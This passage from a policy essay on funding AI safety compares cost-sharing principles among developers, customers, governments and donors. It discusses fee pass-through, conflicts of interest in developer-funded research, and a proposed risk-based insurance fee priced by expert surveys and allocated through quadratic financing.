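| Chip makers and cloud providers | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Customers | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Governments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Donors | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, customers would pay more than half of the cost, although they create hardly any of the risk. Under the ability-to-pay principle, developers would pay only a twentieth. The contributor-pays principle puts the groups' shares in the right order, but it makes developers pay for protection against natural diseases and for the risks created by rivals who have disappeared. The mixed rule avoids these results. Counting developers' wealth double in the $4 billion part, on the grounds that they gained it by endangering people, would raise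 their share by less than $0.2 billion.

Donors never owe more than $0.5 billion, less than a third of what Manifund expects them to give in 2026. Different assumptions would change that figure, but even billionaires have much less to spend than governments do. If this division is roughly right, today's donors are covering costs that developers and governments should pay, and they have good reason to ask for some of that money back.

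The mixed rule inherits some of the problems of Caney's view. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney does not distinguish emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid, and that he asks very little of poor people even when they have created the costs. The first objection is important for AI because some users and developers have better reasons than others to add to the risk. A hospital that needs a capable model to find flaws in its software has a better reason than a developer that trains a slightly larger model to win customers from a rival. A fair rule would charge the developer more for the same risk.

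### Who bears the cost in the end

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects that if developers had to pay for the harm their systems did, they would pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. They would pass on some of a safety fee in the same way. If the developers in the example had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year and recovered all of their $4.7 billion by raising every price by the same percentage, a $20 subscription would cost 94 cents more.

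How much of the cost developers could pass on to customers would depend on competition. If only one developer had to pay, many of its customers could switch to a similar product, so its shareholders would bear most of the cost. Customers would have fewer alternatives if every developer had to pay, but some would still move to open-weight models or foreign services. A fee that drove them to less careful developers could make everyone less safe.

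Higher prices are not a good reason to excuse developers from paying for AI safety. Customers would pay closer to the full cost of what they use, including the cost of protecting other people from it, and those who did not think it was worth the price could cancel. Making developers pay also gives them a reason to reduce the risk, which a tax on everybody would not.

Investors would share the cost unevenly. When a government announced the fee, AI companies' share prices would probably fall, and whoever owned the shares that day, including pension savers, would bear the loss. People who bought later would pay a lower price and lose little. Taxpayers might also bear some of the cost. If a profitable American company could deduct the fee from its taxable income, the government would lose $21 in tax for every $100 the company paid, at the federal rate of 21%. Legislators who wanted developers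 to bear the whole cost could forbid the deduction, as they do for many fines.

### Who chooses the research

Weil points out that liability alone will not produce enough safety research. Research that makes every model safer is a public good, so a developer that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, while its rivals get the rest for free. He suggests prizes and government subsidies, with philanthropy filling some of the gaps.

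Developers could fund this research directly, but then they would influence what researchers study. A scientist who hopes for another grant from a company has a reason not to investigate whether the company's main product should be on the market. Free credits raise a similar worry, because they tie a project to the company's models and the company may not renew the credits. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a nonprofit, but its wealth depends heavily on OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's founders runs the foundation's program on AI risks.

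Some funders take precautions against such conflicts. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but by default gives the shares to a malaria charity, so that it won't profit from the policies its grants support. The Alignment Project takes money from developers, but a government institute leads the work. The project has raised more than £27 million, a small sum for companies the size of these developers, and its contributors can stop giving at any time.

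*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee for every training run above a certain size. In return, the government would insure them against disasters too large for private insurers. The fee would depend on the run's risk. For example, if a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $500 million.

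A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was. To get honest answers, Trout would pay the experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the experts expect 10% of the group to call a run very risky and 25% do, those who said so get a bonus. In theory, experts do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect most others to do the same.

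Developers would still want to understate the danger, because a lower estimate would mean a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and ensuring that most of the experts are independent. Developers might also collude to give low estimates, so he would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

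Trout criticizes the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear power because its fees depended on a plant's maximum output, which gave owners no reason to run the plant more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the fee also took each developer's safeguards into account, it would encourage smaller models but not safer ones. The risk of extinction would be difficult to price at all. At the rate American regulators use to value a life, even a one-in-a-million risk would require a fee of $80 billion, which would in effect ban the training run.

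Trout would spend the revenue on safety research but leave much of the choice of projects to the developers. They and their research partners would propose projects, each developer would contribute to the ones it liked, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. Under the usual formula for this method, known as quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer would therefore receive no public money, while one that gets $1 million from each of four developers would receive $12 million in public money, for a total of $16 million.

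This favors research that several companies want, and they often know best which technical problems they need to solve. But they are unlikely to choose a study that might show they should all stop. The government would set the general agenda through its survey questions, but that helps only a little. A legislature could still adopt Trout's fee but give the money to an independent research council, whose members had no financial ties to developers and could publish whatever they found.

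### Whether high costs favor the largest firms

Some safety costs are about the same for every developer. A $50 million outside evaluation would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. A large company might even support an expensive rule because it would keep smaller rivals out.

If there were fewer developers, they could more easily agree to slow the race, but those that remained would have more power. The experts in the Delphi study ranked the concentration of power among the five most severe risks and gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A rule that reduced the danger from careless small companies could increase the danger from concentrated power.

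A risk-based fee would burden small companies less than a fixed cost if their models were less dangerous. Trout's size threshold would exempt most of them. But a small company can train a very dangerous model, and it then owes the same precautions as a large one. Caney's exemption for the poor would not apply, because it is meant for people who must burn fuel to live decently, and nobody has to train a frontier model for that. A company that cannot afford to make such a model safe should build something else.

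Governments can still make safety cheaper for small companies without lowering the standard. A public institute could test their models for free, using money from the fee, and publish its tools for everyone to use. The largest developers would then pay for much of the testing that their smaller competitors need. They would probably object, though they would also benefit from the reduced risk from their competitors' models.
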